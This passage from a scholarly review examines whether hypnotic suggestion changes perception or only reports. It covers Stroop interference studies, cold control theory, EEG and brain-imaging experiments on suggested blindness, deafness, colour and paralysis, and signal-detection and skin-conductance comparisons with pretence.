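Each student received an induction and the suggestion that words would become meaningless after a clap. The students then did the Stroop task in three conditions, in random order. In one, a clap activated the suggestion. In another, the experimenter asked them to imagine the words as meaningless, explaining that this was not hypnosis and that they could do it just as well voluntarily. In the third, the experimenter asked them not to try to see the words as meaningless.

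The experiment met the conditions for a fair comparison better than the colour study by Kosslyn and colleagues. Students expected about equal success with the suggestion and the request (2.3 and 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 5). They also felt more in control when imagining on request (2.1 on a scale from 0 to 3) than when responding to the suggestion (1.5).

Interference was 100 ms in the normal condition, 72 ms with the suggestion and 68 ms with the request. The table shows how much each condition changed response times from the normal condition. It also includes the first strategy experiment, which used the same kinds of words but different people.

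| Condition | Incongruent | Neutral | Congruent | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | −77 ms | −49 ms | −30 ms | −28 ms |
| Request to imagine | −80 ms | −48 ms | −26 ms | −32 ms |
| Looking away | +7 ms | +72 ms | +89 ms | −65 ms |
| Blurring | +13 ms | +46 ms | +57 ms | −33 ms |

The suggestion and the request had almost the same effect on every type of trial. Both made people faster, with the largest gain on conflicting words. The data were nearly four times more likely if the two reduced interference equally than if the suggestion reduced it more, by about the amount Palfi and colleagues had thought plausible.

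Palfi and colleagues had found the opposite in a pilot experiment with 30 highly suggestible students. The suggestion reduced interference by 34 ms and the request by only 9 ms, and the evidence favoured the suggestion by a factor of four. Before the main experiment, they changed the request to make it clearer that students could do voluntarily what they had done during the induction. They think the change may have motivated students more or helped them see what to do.

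The main experiment deserves more weight because it was larger, was registered in advance and had a clearer request. But the pilot is a reason to keep the question open. Averaging the two results, weighted by their precision, gives the suggestion an advantage of about 8 ms, with a margin of error of roughly 16 ms. A large advantage for hypnosis is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

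A defender of special means could also object that the request was not free of hypnosis. The students said they felt somewhat hypnotized while following it (1.8 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 2.5 for the suggestion and 1.0 for the normal task). Highly suggestible people may slip into responding hypnotically whenever someone asks them to imagine something. The students felt different degrees of control under the request and the suggestion, which counts against this objection, but their answers about whether the meaninglessness felt imagined or perceived only weakly distinguished the two conditions.

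### Cold control theory

Palfi and colleagues designed the experiment to test cold control theory, which holds that people carry out a suggestion on purpose without realizing that they are doing it on purpose. The psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner proposed the theory in 2007. They based it on the idea that a mental state is conscious only if the person has a further thought about being in that state, which philosophers call a higher-order thought. On this view, a person who sees a tree is aware of seeing it only if they also have the thought "I see a tree."

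Cold control theory applies this idea to intentions. A woman forms the same intention, to treat the words as meaningless, whether she is responding to the suggestion or following the request. She has an accurate higher-order thought about that intention only when she is following the request.

Someone who can reduce Stroop interference after a suggestion should therefore be able to reduce it equally well on purpose. The results of the main experiment matched this prediction, but those of the pilot did not. The theory also explains why hypnotic induction matters so little, since people can be mistaken about their intentions without it.

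Palfi and colleagues found that people who benefited more from the suggestion also benefited more from the request (r = 0.70). They took this as a sign that people used the same strategy both times. But the correlation is weak evidence for a shared strategy, because they calculated both benefits by subtracting from the same normal score. A student who happened to do badly in the normal condition would appear to benefit from both. If the three scores varied independently and by the same amount, sharing the normal score would alone produce a correlation of 0.5, and the confidence interval for the observed correlation starts at 0.52.

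The results of people with low hypnotizability are harder to explain with cold control theory. In its simplest version, they differ from highly hypnotizable people only in being more aware of their intentions, so they should be just as able to treat a word as gibberish. Yet in most studies the suggestion helps them less or not at all. Parris and Dienes (2013) found that the suggestion worked only for highly hypnotizable people even when it was given without hypnosis, so a dislike of hypnosis doesn't seem to explain the difference. Palfi and colleagues suggest that highly hypnotizable people try harder when asked to imagine something, and that others would do as well with enough incentive, but nobody had tested this when they proposed it.

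### Whether people still read the words

Raz and colleagues thought that the suggestion stopped people from reading the words. Alternatively, people may read the words as usual but deal better with the conflict afterwards. The Stroop task can help distinguish these explanations because a conflicting word causes two kinds of trouble.

When RED appears in blue ink, the word's meaning clashes with the ink colour (semantic conflict). The word also prompts the person to press the key for red when the correct key is the one for blue (response conflict). A word such as SKY in green ink causes mostly semantic conflict, because it brings blue to mind without naming one of the possible answers. If the suggestion prevented reading, it should reduce both kinds of conflict.

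In two experiments published in 2012, Maria Augustinova and Ludovic Ferrand found that the suggestion reduced response conflict but not semantic conflict. Parris, Dienes and Hodgson reached a similar conclusion in *Application of the ex-Gaussian function to the effect of the word blindness* (2013) by analysing the whole spread of response times instead of only the average. They fitted a curve with a bell-shaped part and a long tail of slow responses. The suggestion affected the part of the curve they associated with response conflict but not the part they associated with semantic conflict.

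These results suggest that people who say the words look meaningless still process their meaning. However, semantic conflict is so small that a reduction would be easy to miss. Augustinova and Ferrand found that it slowed people by around 20 ms, so a suggestion that halved it would speed them up by only 10 ms. In the second strategy experiment by Palfi and colleagues, the standard error was about 13 ms for semantic conflict itself, before measuring any change in it. The lower activity in visual areas reported in 2005 also fits poorly with the idea that the suggestion affects only the choice of response. Studies of the brain's electrical responses have produced conflicting results about which stage changes.

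The wording of the suggestion seems to matter. Palfi and colleagues cite MacLeod's finding that highly hypnotizable people did not improve when told they could no longer read. The suggestion apparently had to describe the words as gibberish. If it worked by switching off reading, telling people that they could not read should have worked at least as well.

Palfi and colleagues propose that people imagine a world in which the words have no meaning, and that this somehow helps them resolve the conflict between responses. They may still see RED clearly but experience it as a word from a foreign language. This would explain how someone could honestly report that the words were meaningless while their brain still processed the meaning, but nobody has shown how imagining this would make them respond faster.

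### What remains of the three accounts

People's claims that they don't understand the words cannot explain why they respond faster, so a report-only account needs another explanation. The best available is that people hold back when doing the task normally. The students in Palfi and colleagues' main experiment had all heard the suggestion before they did the normal condition, and could guess that the researchers expected it to help. A student who paid a little less attention in the normal condition would make the suggestion look effective without ever doing better than usual.

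Comparing the two sets of experiments makes this worry more concrete. The 48 highly suggestible students took 868 ms on conflicting words and 768 ms on neutral ones in the normal condition, and 791 and 719 ms with the suggestion. The 57 students in the strategy experiment, who were not told about any suggestion, took 808 and 730 ms. The highly suggestible students had therefore improved to about the level that other students reached without help.

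This comparison is loose, because the groups differed and the strategy experiment limited each response to two seconds. It also does not fit the pilot, where the suggestion reduced interference to 26 ms, well below the unselected students' 78 ms. For holding back to explain the effect, it would have to be more common among highly suggestible people, since low responders usually show little or no effect. A better test would measure normal performance before anyone mentions hypnosis or imagination.

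The students' descriptions of their experience are less convincing than their response times. They said the meaning of the words was completely clear on 84% of trials in the normal condition, 54% with the suggestion and 53% with the request. With the request, students who reported a larger loss of meaning had a larger drop in interference, about 18 ms for every 10 percentage points. With the suggestion, the figure was only about 8 ms, and the evidence for a link was inconclusive on three of the four questions about meaning. Some students may have reported meaninglessness after the suggestion because it was the expected answer, even if the suggestion also helped them respond faster.

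Highly suggestible people voluntarily achieved what the suggestion did when Palfi and colleagues asked them to. Raz and colleagues had thought this was impossible, which was why the Stroop results first seemed to support the special-means account. The account could still be right about a small additional benefit, or about a few exceptional people whom group averages hide.

The ordinary-means account fits the results best, though no one has identified the means with confidence. Looking away and blurring one's vision produce the wrong pattern of response times. Imagining the words as gibberish produces the right pattern, but Palfi and colleagues asked only highly suggestible people to do it. If people across the whole range of hypnotizability could speed up this way, there would be little reason to think the suggestion gives anyone a special ability. If only the highly hypnotizable could do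 it, their advantage would have to involve more than being unaware of what they intend.

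## How early in the brain's response suggestion takes effect

The colour scans of 2000 and the Stroop scans of 2005 showed that suggestion can change activity in visual areas, but the scans are too slow to reveal when the change begins. A visual area that responds weakly from the moment a picture appears would look the same on a scan as one that responds normally at first and weakly later, but EEG can distinguish the two.

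### Why timing matters

A change in the brain's response within 100 to 200 ms comes too early to result from how people choose to describe what they saw. Even pressing a key in the Stroop task took people about 700 ms. A change after about 300 ms is harder to interpret, because by then a person may be judging what she saw or deciding how to respond.

Even an early change in the brain's response can have an ordinary cause. In most experiments the suggestion lasts for a whole block of trials, so before each picture appears, participants can look to one side, let their eyes lose focus or think about something else. Any of these can weaken the brain's first response. If the early response is unchanged, it is less likely that participants were looking away.

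Researchers divide an event-related potential into components, which they name by direction and order. The N1 is the first large negative wave, and the P2 is the second positive one. Some names give the approximate time in milliseconds instead of the order, so the N1 is also called the N100. The times below vary with the sense being stimulated and the task.

| Component | Time after the stimulus | What researchers usually take it to reflect |
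|---|---|---|
| P1 | about 100 ms | The first processing of a picture in visual cortex |
| N1 (N100) | 80–170 ms | Early attention to a stimulus and telling it apart from others |
| P2 (P200) | 170–270 ms | Analysis of features such as colour and size |
| P3b (part of the P3, or P300) | 300–500 ms | Recognizing a stimulus and linking it to the task |
| N400 | about 400 ms | Processing of meaning, with a larger wave when a word does not fit |

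### An imagined board in front of the screen

In *Hypnotic hallucination alters evoked potentials* (1985), David Spiegel and colleagues had six highly hypnotizable people imagine something blocking their view of a visual stimulus. The later components of their brain response became smaller. Six people are too few to show how general the effect is, but a group in Jena, Germany, later ran a similar experiment with ten times as many.

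In *The Power of mind*, Schmidt, Hecht and colleagues (2017) tested 20 people each of low, medium and high hypnotizability. Participants first handled a real wooden board. After an induction, the hypnotist suggested that a board like it stood in front of their eyes and hid the screen. Triangles, circles and squares then appeared one at a time, each for half a second. About 80% were triangles, 10% circles and 10% squares, and participants silently counted the squares. They also did the task without hypnosis or suggestion, and half did that version first.

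The imagined board made people's counts about 20% less accurate. The highly hypnotizable group counted almost perfectly without the suggestion but missed about 43% of the squares with it. The P3b to the squares shrank by more than a third, from 12.1 to 7.7 microvolts, while the N1 and P2 did not change significantly. People with a smaller P3b during hypnosis tended to count less accurately (r = 0.56), and those whose P3b had shrunk more tended to describe the board as more real (r = 0.54).

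The missed squares alone probably cannot explain the smaller P3b. Participants counted about 93% of the squares in the control condition and 73% with the suggestion. If missed squares had produced no P3b and counted squares a normal one, the average would have fallen by only about a fifth. Even the counted squares must have produced a weaker response, unless some of the counts were guesses. The researchers could not examine the counted squares separately, because participants gave only a total at the end.

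An eye tracker and a video confirmed that people kept their eyes open, and they blinked less during hypnosis than in the control condition. *Suggested visual blockade during hypnosis* (Franz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reanalyses the same recordings and argues that the normal N1 and P2 also rule out looking away or blurring as the whole explanation. That argument is reasonable for large changes in gaze, but small ones are harder to exclude. Only about 23 squares per person remained in each condition after the team discarded noisy trials, so the reanalysis could easily have missed a slight reduction in the early components.

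A real board would hide every shape equally, but the reanalysis found a clearly smaller P3b for the squares, a slightly smaller response to the frequent shape, and no significant change in the response to the rare shape that people were supposed to ignore.

Franz and colleagues describe a model of the P3b that helps to interpret this pattern:

P3b size = f(E × (P + M))

E is how much of the stimulus gets through, which depends on how distinct it is and how much attention it receives. P is how improbable the stimulus is, and M is how much it matters for the task. f is an unspecified function, which can be left out for a rough illustration. Suppose that E is 1 and that the squares and the shape to be ignored are both rare, with P = 1. If M is 2 for the squares and 0 for the ignored shape, the squares score 3 and the ignored shape scores 1. If a board blocked half of the visual information,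 E would fall to 0.5 and the scores would drop to 1.5 and 0.5. If people instead treated the squares as half as important, M for the squares would fall to 1 and their score to 2, while the ignored shape would still score 1.

The evidence fits the second case better. The suggestion apparently made people less likely to treat a square as something to count, without doing much to hide the shapes. The small drop for the frequent shape fits this explanation less well, and a reduction for the ignored shape may have been too small to detect. Franz and colleagues propose that people dealt with two contradictory instructions, to see nothing and to count squares, by paying attention only some of the time. Participants' descriptions support this. Some said that the board was sometimes solid and sometimes transparent like a cloud, so they could see the shapes behind it.

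The study is weaker evidence against the report-only account than the size of the P3b effect suggests, because people can count badly on purpose, and someone who stops trying to count squares will probably have a smaller P3b to them. The control condition also lacked an induction, so relaxation could have contributed. Even people with low hypnotizability counted worse during hypnosis. In the original analysis, the P3b fell most in the highly hypnotizable group, but the reanalysis, which covered the whole scalp instead of one electrode, found no reliable difference between the groups. Franz and colleagues think their broader method was less sensitive to a small local effect.

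The reanalysis also estimated where the brain's response to the squares had weakened. One place was the fusiform gyrus, which contains colour areas. Activity there peaked about 390 ms after a square appeared, long after the unchanged N1. Such estimates are approximate, but they show why a PET or fMRI scan alone can mislead. Reduced fusiform activity could look as if the brain had barely registered the squares, even if its first response to them was normal.

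### A woman who reported hearing no tones

People with an imagined board still saw many of the squares. In *Hypnotic Induction of Deafness to Elementary Sounds*, Munoz Musat, Rohaut and colleagues (2022) looked for a more complete effect in one highly hypnotizable 24-year-old woman. The hypnotist suggested that she could not hear simple sounds but could still hear voices. He then played test sounds, and she signalled with a movement whether she had heard them. She reported hearing them after the first two attempts to induce deafness, but not after the third.

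The woman listened to series of five short sounds before and after this suggestion. The last sound was different in a third of the series, and in the rest all five were the same. An unexpected sound normally produces a mismatch negativity after roughly 150 ms, followed by a P3. The mismatch negativity can occur even when people are not paying attention. When the woman reported deafness, the P3 disappeared, but the P1 and the mismatch negativity remained, so her brain had evidently registered the sounds and detected the different one.

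Another positive wave appeared before the usual time of the P3, but only during suggested deafness. The team tentatively traced it to the anterior cingulate cortex and proposed that this region was actively keeping the sounds out of awareness. On their account, the woman deliberately adopts a mental attitude towards the sounds, and ordinary cognitive control then produces the deafness. This is a version of the ordinary-means account, although the experiment did not test whether she could have achieved the same effect without hypnosis.

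She had no task except to listen, so the missing P3 could reflect a failure to listen but not a failure to count or press a key. The deafness recording also came second every time, when the sounds were no longer new. The team had planned to check for this with a third recording after hypnosis, but the electrodes had dried out by then, which made the data unusable.

### Colours suggested for one shape

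The most striking report of an early effect is *A Preconscious Neural Mechanism of Hypnotically Altered Colors*, in which a team led by Mika Koivisto studied two highly hypnotizable women, called TS-H and RM. TS-H is the office worker from an earlier study that presented her eye movements as a sign of a hypnotic state.

Red and blue squares, triangles and circles flashed on a screen for 24 ms each in random order. The women had to respond to one colour, such as red. Before some blocks, they received a posthypnotic suggestion that one shape would always be that colour ("all triangles are red"), along with a suggestion to forget this instruction. Before other blocks, the researchers asked them to behave as if they had received such a suggestion.

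Suggestions about a single shape make preparation harder than suggestions about the whole screen. A woman who receives the suggestion about triangles cannot know whether the next shape will be a triangle, so she cannot prepare by relaxing her eyes before each one. Her brain has to recognize the shape before it can treat triangles differently, although she can still watch for triangles.

After the suggestion, TS-H responded to 96% of the shapes that were supposed to change colour as if they had changed, compared with 44% when she pretended. RM showed the opposite pattern, with 31% after the suggestion and 95% when pretending. She explained that she sometimes saw one colour but felt that it was another, so the same button press could stand for either experience. She never treated a red circle as blue when the researchers told her to respond only to what she saw, but did so 75% of the time when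 they told her to go by what she felt.

TS-H's EEG differed between suggestion and pretence 70 to 120 ms after a shape appeared. After the suggestion, activity at 22 cycles per second at the back of her head was stronger for the shape named in the suggestion than for the other shapes (1.96 against 0.88 µV). It was not stronger for that shape when she pretended (0.99 against 1.43 µV). The pattern held across three sessions. RM, who did not see altered colours, did not show this effect after the suggestion.

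The researchers concluded that TS-H's brain compared each shape with the suggestion before she was aware of the shape, and then changed its perceived colour. To check that she had not ignored the named shape when pretending, they measured a later wave that becomes more negative when people attend to a particular feature. This wave was about equally strong in both conditions, which suggests that she attended to the named shape both times. But it was largest 200 to 300 ms after the shape appeared, so it cannot show that her attention was also equal at 100 ms.

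For TS-H, the early signal was larger for all the shapes named in the suggestion, including those that already had the suggested colour. It is therefore evidence that her brain picked out the triangles quickly, but not that it was processing blue as red. The signal's timing is also slightly uncertain, because one cycle of a 22-per-second rhythm lasts about 45 ms and the time window covers little more than one cycle.

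Even so, this is better evidence against the report-only account than a late P3b effect. TS-H is unlikely to have produced a difference between shapes within about a tenth of a second by choosing what to say. But the statistics compare blocks of trials from the same woman, so they can show only that the effect was reliable in her, not how common it is among other people. The researchers describe people like her as very rare.

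### Hallucinated and imagined faces

Comparing hypnotic suggestion with imagining is more useful than comparing it with pretending, since a person can pretend by pressing the wrong button without picturing anything. *Beyond imagination* (Lanfranco and colleagues, 2021) compared hallucinating faces, imagining them and looking at real ones in very highly hypnotizable people who had shown that they could hallucinate. The main measure was the N170, a negative wave that occurs about 170 ms after a picture appears and is especially strong for faces.

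Activity over the right side of the brain differed between hallucinated and imagined faces. Lanfranco and colleagues took this to mean that hallucination engages visual processing more strongly than imagery does. If they are right, this is some of the best electrical evidence for the special-means account. But choosing participants for their ability to hallucinate biases the comparison towards hallucination, as in the colour experiment of 2000. The comparison would be more convincing if participants had expected as much success at imagining as at hallucinating.

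### Two suggestions for the same Stroop task

Suggestions that help people ignore a word can affect the brain's early responses too. In *Now You See One Letter, Now You See Meaningless Symbols*, Perri and colleagues recorded EEG from the 17 people who made fewer Stroop errors after either of two suggestions but responded no faster. The perceptual suggestion told them that the central letter would look very bright and hold their gaze, while the other letters would look blurred and distant. The semantic suggestion told them that they would see characters from an unknown language.

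| Brain response | Perceptual suggestion | Semantic suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal activity in the 400 ms before the word | Increased | No clear change |
| P1, 100 ms | No change | No change |
| Frontal negative wave, 120 ms | Larger | Larger |
| N1, 160 ms | Smaller | Smaller |
| Left frontal positive wave, 180 ms | No clear change | Smaller |
| N300, linked to conflict | No change | No change |
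| Late positive wave, 600–900 ms | No change | No change |

This is almost the opposite of the imagined-board result, where early responses stayed the same and late ones shrank. The tasks plausibly explain the difference. The board was supposed to stop people from seeing the shapes they were counting. In the Stroop task, they still had to identify a colour and press a key on every trial, so the suggestion only directed them to a different part or aspect of the stimulus and gave them no reason to stop processing it.

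Perri and colleagues think the smaller N1 reflects less effort to distinguish the letters. The wave at 180 ms fell by about 43% under the semantic suggestion, from 1.96 to 1.11 µV. They traced this wave to the left temporal lobe and suggest it reflects the analysis of letter strings before their meaning is available. People given the semantic suggestion may have processed the letters less thoroughly but still understood the words, since the later responses to conflict were unchanged. That would agree with Augustinova and Ferrand's behavioural studies, in which suggestion left the conflict between meanings intact.

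However, Perri and colleagues cite two experiments in which a posthypnotic suggestion removed the effect of conflicting words on the N400, which implies that the suggestion interfered with processing the words' meaning. The suggestions differed between studies, and in at least one of the two experiments people were told they would be unable to read. Perri and colleagues also tested only 17 people, so they could have missed a modest change in the later waves.

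Ordinary attention could explain the early effects in this experiment. The increase in frontal activity before the word appeared is a direct sign that people given the perceptual suggestion were preparing for it. Gaze may also have contributed. The task instructions were to keep looking at a cross just below the word, but one suggestion drew people's eyes to the central letter and the other was to look straight at the characters. The unchanged P1 is evidence against a large shift in what reached the eye. No one received the same instructions without hypnosis, so the experiment cannot show whether the suggestions did more than a request to focus on one letter would have done.

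### Early and late responses to pain

Painful stimuli also produce a series of waves, from early ones linked to the first processing of the signal to later ones linked to attention and evaluation. In his 2026 review, *Toward a Predictive Coding Account of Hypnotic Hypoalgesia*, De Pascalis concludes that suggestions of pain relief affect the later waves more consistently than the early ones, especially those from about 200 ms onwards. Suggestions of stronger pain can enlarge some of the same waves.

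The results are more mixed than that conclusion may suggest. De Pascalis lists seven studies in which the later waves shrank and five in which earlier waves did, including the N100 and N140. Two studies appear in both lists. The early reductions occurred mainly in highly hypnotizable people or with strong suggestions. In six further studies, people reported less pain even though their early or overall brain responses had not fallen. De Pascalis did not formally assess the studies' quality, so we can't tell from these counts how often each result would occur in well-run experiments.

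The six studies that found no reduction do not show whether people felt less pain or only reported less, and neither does an unchanged Neurologic Pain Signature. The early reductions in highly hypnotizable people are harder to explain as a change in reporting, but attention can also reduce the N100.

Studies of touch without pain mostly find late effects as well. De Pascalis describes an experiment that used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields with timing as precise as that of EEG. After a suggestion that the left hand was numb, vibrating the hand produced weaker rhythmic activity in the right insula from 214 ms and in part of the left frontal lobe from 253 ms. A second experiment indicated that attention alone did not explain the change. *Hypnotic suggestions cognitively penetrate tactile perception through top-down modulation of semantic contents* tested 13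 people who were told that a finger was bigger or smaller than usual. The suggestions had only a weak effect on the brain's response to nerve stimulation, between about 80 and 140 ms (p = 0.046), and neither suggestion differed reliably from hypnosis alone.

### The stage at which suggestion acts

A suggestion that something will disappear usually seems to change how the brain selects, evaluates or uses information about a stimulus it has registered. A real board, earplug or anaesthetic would instead weaken the signal from the start. Earlier effects are more likely when the suggestion is to look for or attend to something, such as a triangle or a central letter. The ordinary-means account predicts roughly this pattern. Only the face experiment by Lanfranco and colleagues comes close to supporting the special-means account.

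Whether a late change alters experience depends partly on what the P3b represents. Munoz Musat and colleagues interpret their results using global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of a stimulus only when information about it spreads widely across the brain, a few hundred milliseconds after the stimulus arrives. On this theory, the woman without a P3 did not hear the sounds. If the P3b instead reflects the link between a stimulus and a task, she may have heard them and treated them as irrelevant.

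The P3b alone cannot settle this, because people can also reduce it when they are only acting. In *Suggested deafness during hypnosis and simulation of hypnosis* (Franz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020), 48 people heard tones after a suggestion that earplugs blocked their hearing, and again while pretending to be hypnotized and deaf. Their P3b shrank by a similar amount both times.

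## Comparisons with pretence, and the problem of willing participants

Experiments on hypnotic paralysis have been better than the earplug experiment at telling suggestion apart from pretence. All the participants keep a limb still, but only those given the suggestion say they cannot move it.

### Suggested and feigned paralysis

*Differential brain activations during intentionally simulated and subjectively experienced paralysis* (Ward, Oakley and colleagues, 2003) reports PET scans of 12 hypnotized people. For half of the scans, the researchers suggested that the left leg was paralysed. For the other half, the leg was normal and they asked participants to feign paralysis.

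Suggested paralysis produced more activity than feigned paralysis in the right orbitofrontal cortex (the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes), the right cerebellum, and the left thalamus and putamen. Feigned paralysis produced more activity in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (on the lower side of the frontal lobe) and in several regions at the back of the right hemisphere. Ward and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of paralysis have different causes in the brain.

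Because the same people were hypnotized both times, neither their hypnotizability nor the induction can explain the difference. However, Deeley, Oakley and colleagues object in *The functional anatomy of suggested limb paralysis* (2013) that earlier studies did not check whether people were equally deeply hypnotized in each condition. Cojan and colleagues found in 2009 that hypnosis raised orbitofrontal activity whatever people were doing with their hands, so if pretending made Ward's participants feel less hypnotized, their orbitofrontal activity could have dropped for that reason alone.

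In *Conversion hystérique, hypnose et imagerie cérébrale*, Waber (2010) describes the 2009 experiment, which he helped to run. Twelve highly hypnotizable people did a task during fMRI, with and without hypnosis. A grey picture of a left or right hand told them which hand to prepare. One to five seconds later, the picture turned green if they should press a button or red if they should not. Under hypnosis, they received the suggestion that their left hand was too stiff and heavy to move. Six other people did the task without hypnosis while pretending that their left hand was paralysed.

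| Measure | Normal | Suggested paralysis | Feigned paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right motor cortex, preparing the left hand | Active | Active | Active |
| Right motor cortex, at the signal to move the left hand | Active | Not active | Not active |
| Right inferior frontal gyrus | Active when holding back a movement | Active throughout, even when the right hand moved | Active when holding back or pretending |
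| Strongest links with right motor cortex | Premotor cortex, cerebellum | Precuneus, angular gyrus | Premotor cortex, cerebellum |

The pretenders apparently stopped the left hand the way anyone cancels a movement. While preparing to move the left hand, the hypnotized group also had extra activity in the precuneus, a region on the brain's inner surface involved in imagery and thoughts about oneself. The team proposed that mental images and memories of the suggestion had taken control of the movement.

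That is plausible, but the pretenders were a separate group of only six people, and they had no hypnotic induction. The right inferior frontal gyrus was active even when hypnotized people moved the healthy hand, so its activity probably reflects hypnosis in general more than the paralysis.

Deeley and colleagues avoided the problem with the induction by scanning eight hypnotized people before and after a suggestion that their left arm was paralysed. When participants tried to move a joystick with that arm, the suggestion increased activity in the anterior cingulate and in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. The researchers took the increase in the supplementary motor area as a sign that participants really were trying to move. But they tested no pretenders, and in the 2009 experiment pretenders showed the same preparation for movement in motor cortex as the other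 participants. Signs of planning may therefore not distinguish people who try to move and fail from people who only pretend to try. Moreover, Ward and colleagues had found no difference in the anterior cingulate.

Even a reliable difference from pretenders would not show that the hypnotized people were telling the truth. Suppose a man keeps his hand still by picturing it set in plaster, though he could move it if he liked. A pretender keeps his hand still by cancelling each movement and thinking about how a paralysed person would look. Their scans would probably differ, because one is imagining and the other is acting. But if the first man said that he had tried to move his hand and failed, he would be lying too. The comparison would show only that he was not doing what the pretender did. A useful third group would deliberately imagine a stiff hand without any suggestion that it was paralysed,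 much as Derbyshire and colleagues compared suggested pain with imagined pain.

Doctors face a similar problem with functional neurological disorder, in which people have symptoms such as paralysis without damage that would explain them. *Imaging biomarkers in functional neurological disorders* describes how scans have challenged the old assumption that these patients are faking. Waber's team gave the hand task to one such patient, a 36-year-old woman with a weak left hand. Her right inferior frontal gyrus did not become active when she was supposed to move that hand, unlike the pretenders'. She also had extra activity in a frontal region involved in emotion, which the hypnotized group did not, although both she and that group had stronger links between the motor cortex and the precuneus. Waber calls the results from this single patient preliminary. They do suggest that a hand can stay still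 for more than two reasons, so a person can differ from the pretenders without resembling the patient.

### Skin conductance and honesty

In 1994 Kinnunen and colleagues tested honesty more directly. They compared people who responded strongly to hypnotic suggestions with low responders asked to pretend that they did. After the suggestions, they asked questions such as whether the person had really been unable to bend an arm, and recorded skin conductance during the answers. Skin conducts electricity better when people are tense, because they sweat slightly. By this measure, the high responders were mostly telling the truth and the low responders were not.

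In a follow-up, *Is the hypnotized subject complying?*, Kinnunen and colleagues (2001) avoided relying on low responders as the comparison. They gave some suggestions in the usual way and others while urging people to comply. People behaved as suggested and reported the suggested experiences in both conditions, but only their reports after the usual suggestions met the researchers' criterion for truthfulness. Compliance can therefore produce the suggested behaviour and reports without the bodily signs that the researchers took to indicate honesty.

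It is less certain whether these signs indicate honesty. Thackray and Orne (1968), in *A comparison of physiological indices in detection of deception*, recorded eight bodily measures from 30 people in a mock crime. Only two measures of the skin's electrical activity and one of blood volume in the finger detected deception consistently better than chance. Skin conductance was thus a sensible choice, but a measure can beat chance and still be too unreliable to show whether a particular person is lying. The skin responds to arousal of any kind, and someone told to deceive an experimenter has more reason to be tense than someone with nothing to hide.

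Hypnosis may also affect the skin directly. *Hypnotic Modulation of Autonomic Nervous System (ANS) Activity* describes an experiment by Gruzelier and colleagues in which people heard tones while hypnotized or while simulating hypnosis. Compared with a baseline, their skin responses faded faster under hypnosis and more slowly during simulation. This difference appeared without anyone having to lie. If the same effect occurred in the 1994 study, hypnotized people would have looked more honest than simulators even if both groups had lied equally. The review also describes an experiment that found no substantial difference in skin activity, heart rate or breathing between hypnotized women and women who were pretending, but with six women in each group, it could have missed any difference that wasn't very large.

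The follow-up is less open to this objection because people received hypnotic suggestions under both instructions, but urging someone to comply could still make her tense. Skin measurements also show, at best, whether a person believes her own answer. A woman who holds her arm straight without realizing that she is doing it on purpose, as cold control theory proposes, would honestly say that she could not bend it.

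### Missing a sound and declining to report it

Experimenters who know when a stimulus is present can also use signal detection theory to analyse people's reports. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a stimulus from its absence, from the criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she reports a stimulus. Experimenters calculate both from the hit rate, which is how often she reports a stimulus when it is present, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often she reports one when it is absent.

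sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(80%) is 0.84, z(50%) is 0, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(4.6%) is about −1.68. Suppose a hypnotist suggests deafness to a woman who normally hears 80% of faint tones and has a false-alarm rate of 20%. The table gives three possible results.

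| Case | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the suggestion | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| She needs more evidence to say yes | 50% | 4.6% | 1.68 | 0.84 |
| Tones are harder to tell from silence | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| She hears as before but withholds half of her yeses | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |

In the first case after the suggestion, she misses more tones but also has fewer false alarms, and she can tell tones from silence as well as before. In the second case, her hit rate is the same as in the first, but her sensitivity has halved. The criterion rises in the second case too, although she demands no more evidence than before. The formula measures the criterion from the midpoint between the typical evidence for silence and for a tone, and that midpoint has fallen because the tones now produce weaker evidence.

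The criterion can change even when her reports are honest, because her brain also has to classify weak activity in the auditory system as a tone or noise. If she expects silence, it may need more evidence before she experiences a tone at all, which raises the criterion. A loss of sensitivity doesn't establish a change in what she hears either, since she may have stopped listening or, in a visual task, looked away. In the last row of the table, sensitivity falls by more than a third without any change in what she hears.

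In their earplug experiment, Franz and colleagues played people 500 tones in each condition and asked them to press a key for one kind, which made up a tenth of the total. People caught 92% of these targets in the control condition, 48% after the suggestion of deafness and 29% when pretending. False alarms stayed at about 1%. Putting these averages into the formula gives sensitivities of roughly 3.7, 2.3 and 1.8. Among highly hypnotizable people, sensitivity was practically the same under hypnosis and during pretence. People can therefore produce a large loss of sensitivity on request.

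There were also too few false alarms to separate worse hearing from a stricter criterion for pressing the key. If sensitivity had stayed at 3.7 while hits fell to 48%, the false-alarm rate would have had to drop below one in 10,000. Each condition had only 450 non-target tones, so a few accidental key presses could make a stricter criterion look like worse hearing.

One measure, rated loudness, did distinguish the conditions. Highly hypnotizable people rated the tones as quieter after the suggestion than after pretending, even though the researchers had asked them to rate honestly how loud the tones had sounded while they pretended. This favours a change in experience, but the ratings are also self-reports, so Franz and colleagues could not tell whether people had heard the tones differently or had picked up different cues about the expected answer.

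Of the highly hypnotizable participants, 54% said that they had felt hypnotized while simulating, as did 42% of those low in hypnotizability, so the simulation was not entirely pretence. Some may also have simulated by ignoring the tones, which would shrink the P3b. If the hypnotized and simulating groups have the same brain response, the reason could be that the hypnotized people were acting or that the simulators had actually stopped listening.

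### Complying by changing one's experience

All of these comparisons treat compliance and a real change in experience as alternatives. Zoltan Dienes and Peter Lush argued in 2023 that the two often occur together, because people can please an experimenter through phenomenological control, which means unknowingly changing their experience to suit their goals. On their view, this also happens outside hypnosis, including in psychology experiments, where it is often clear which experience the researcher hopes for.

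Corneille and Lush distinguish three ways a participant can give an experimenter what she wants. If told that a grey pattern is red, he can fake it by saying "red" while seeing grey, or he can knowingly imagine red. He can also use phenomenological control, in which he sees red, or seems to himself to see it, without recognizing his part in producing the experience. His motive may be the same in all three cases, but he would believe his report only in the last.

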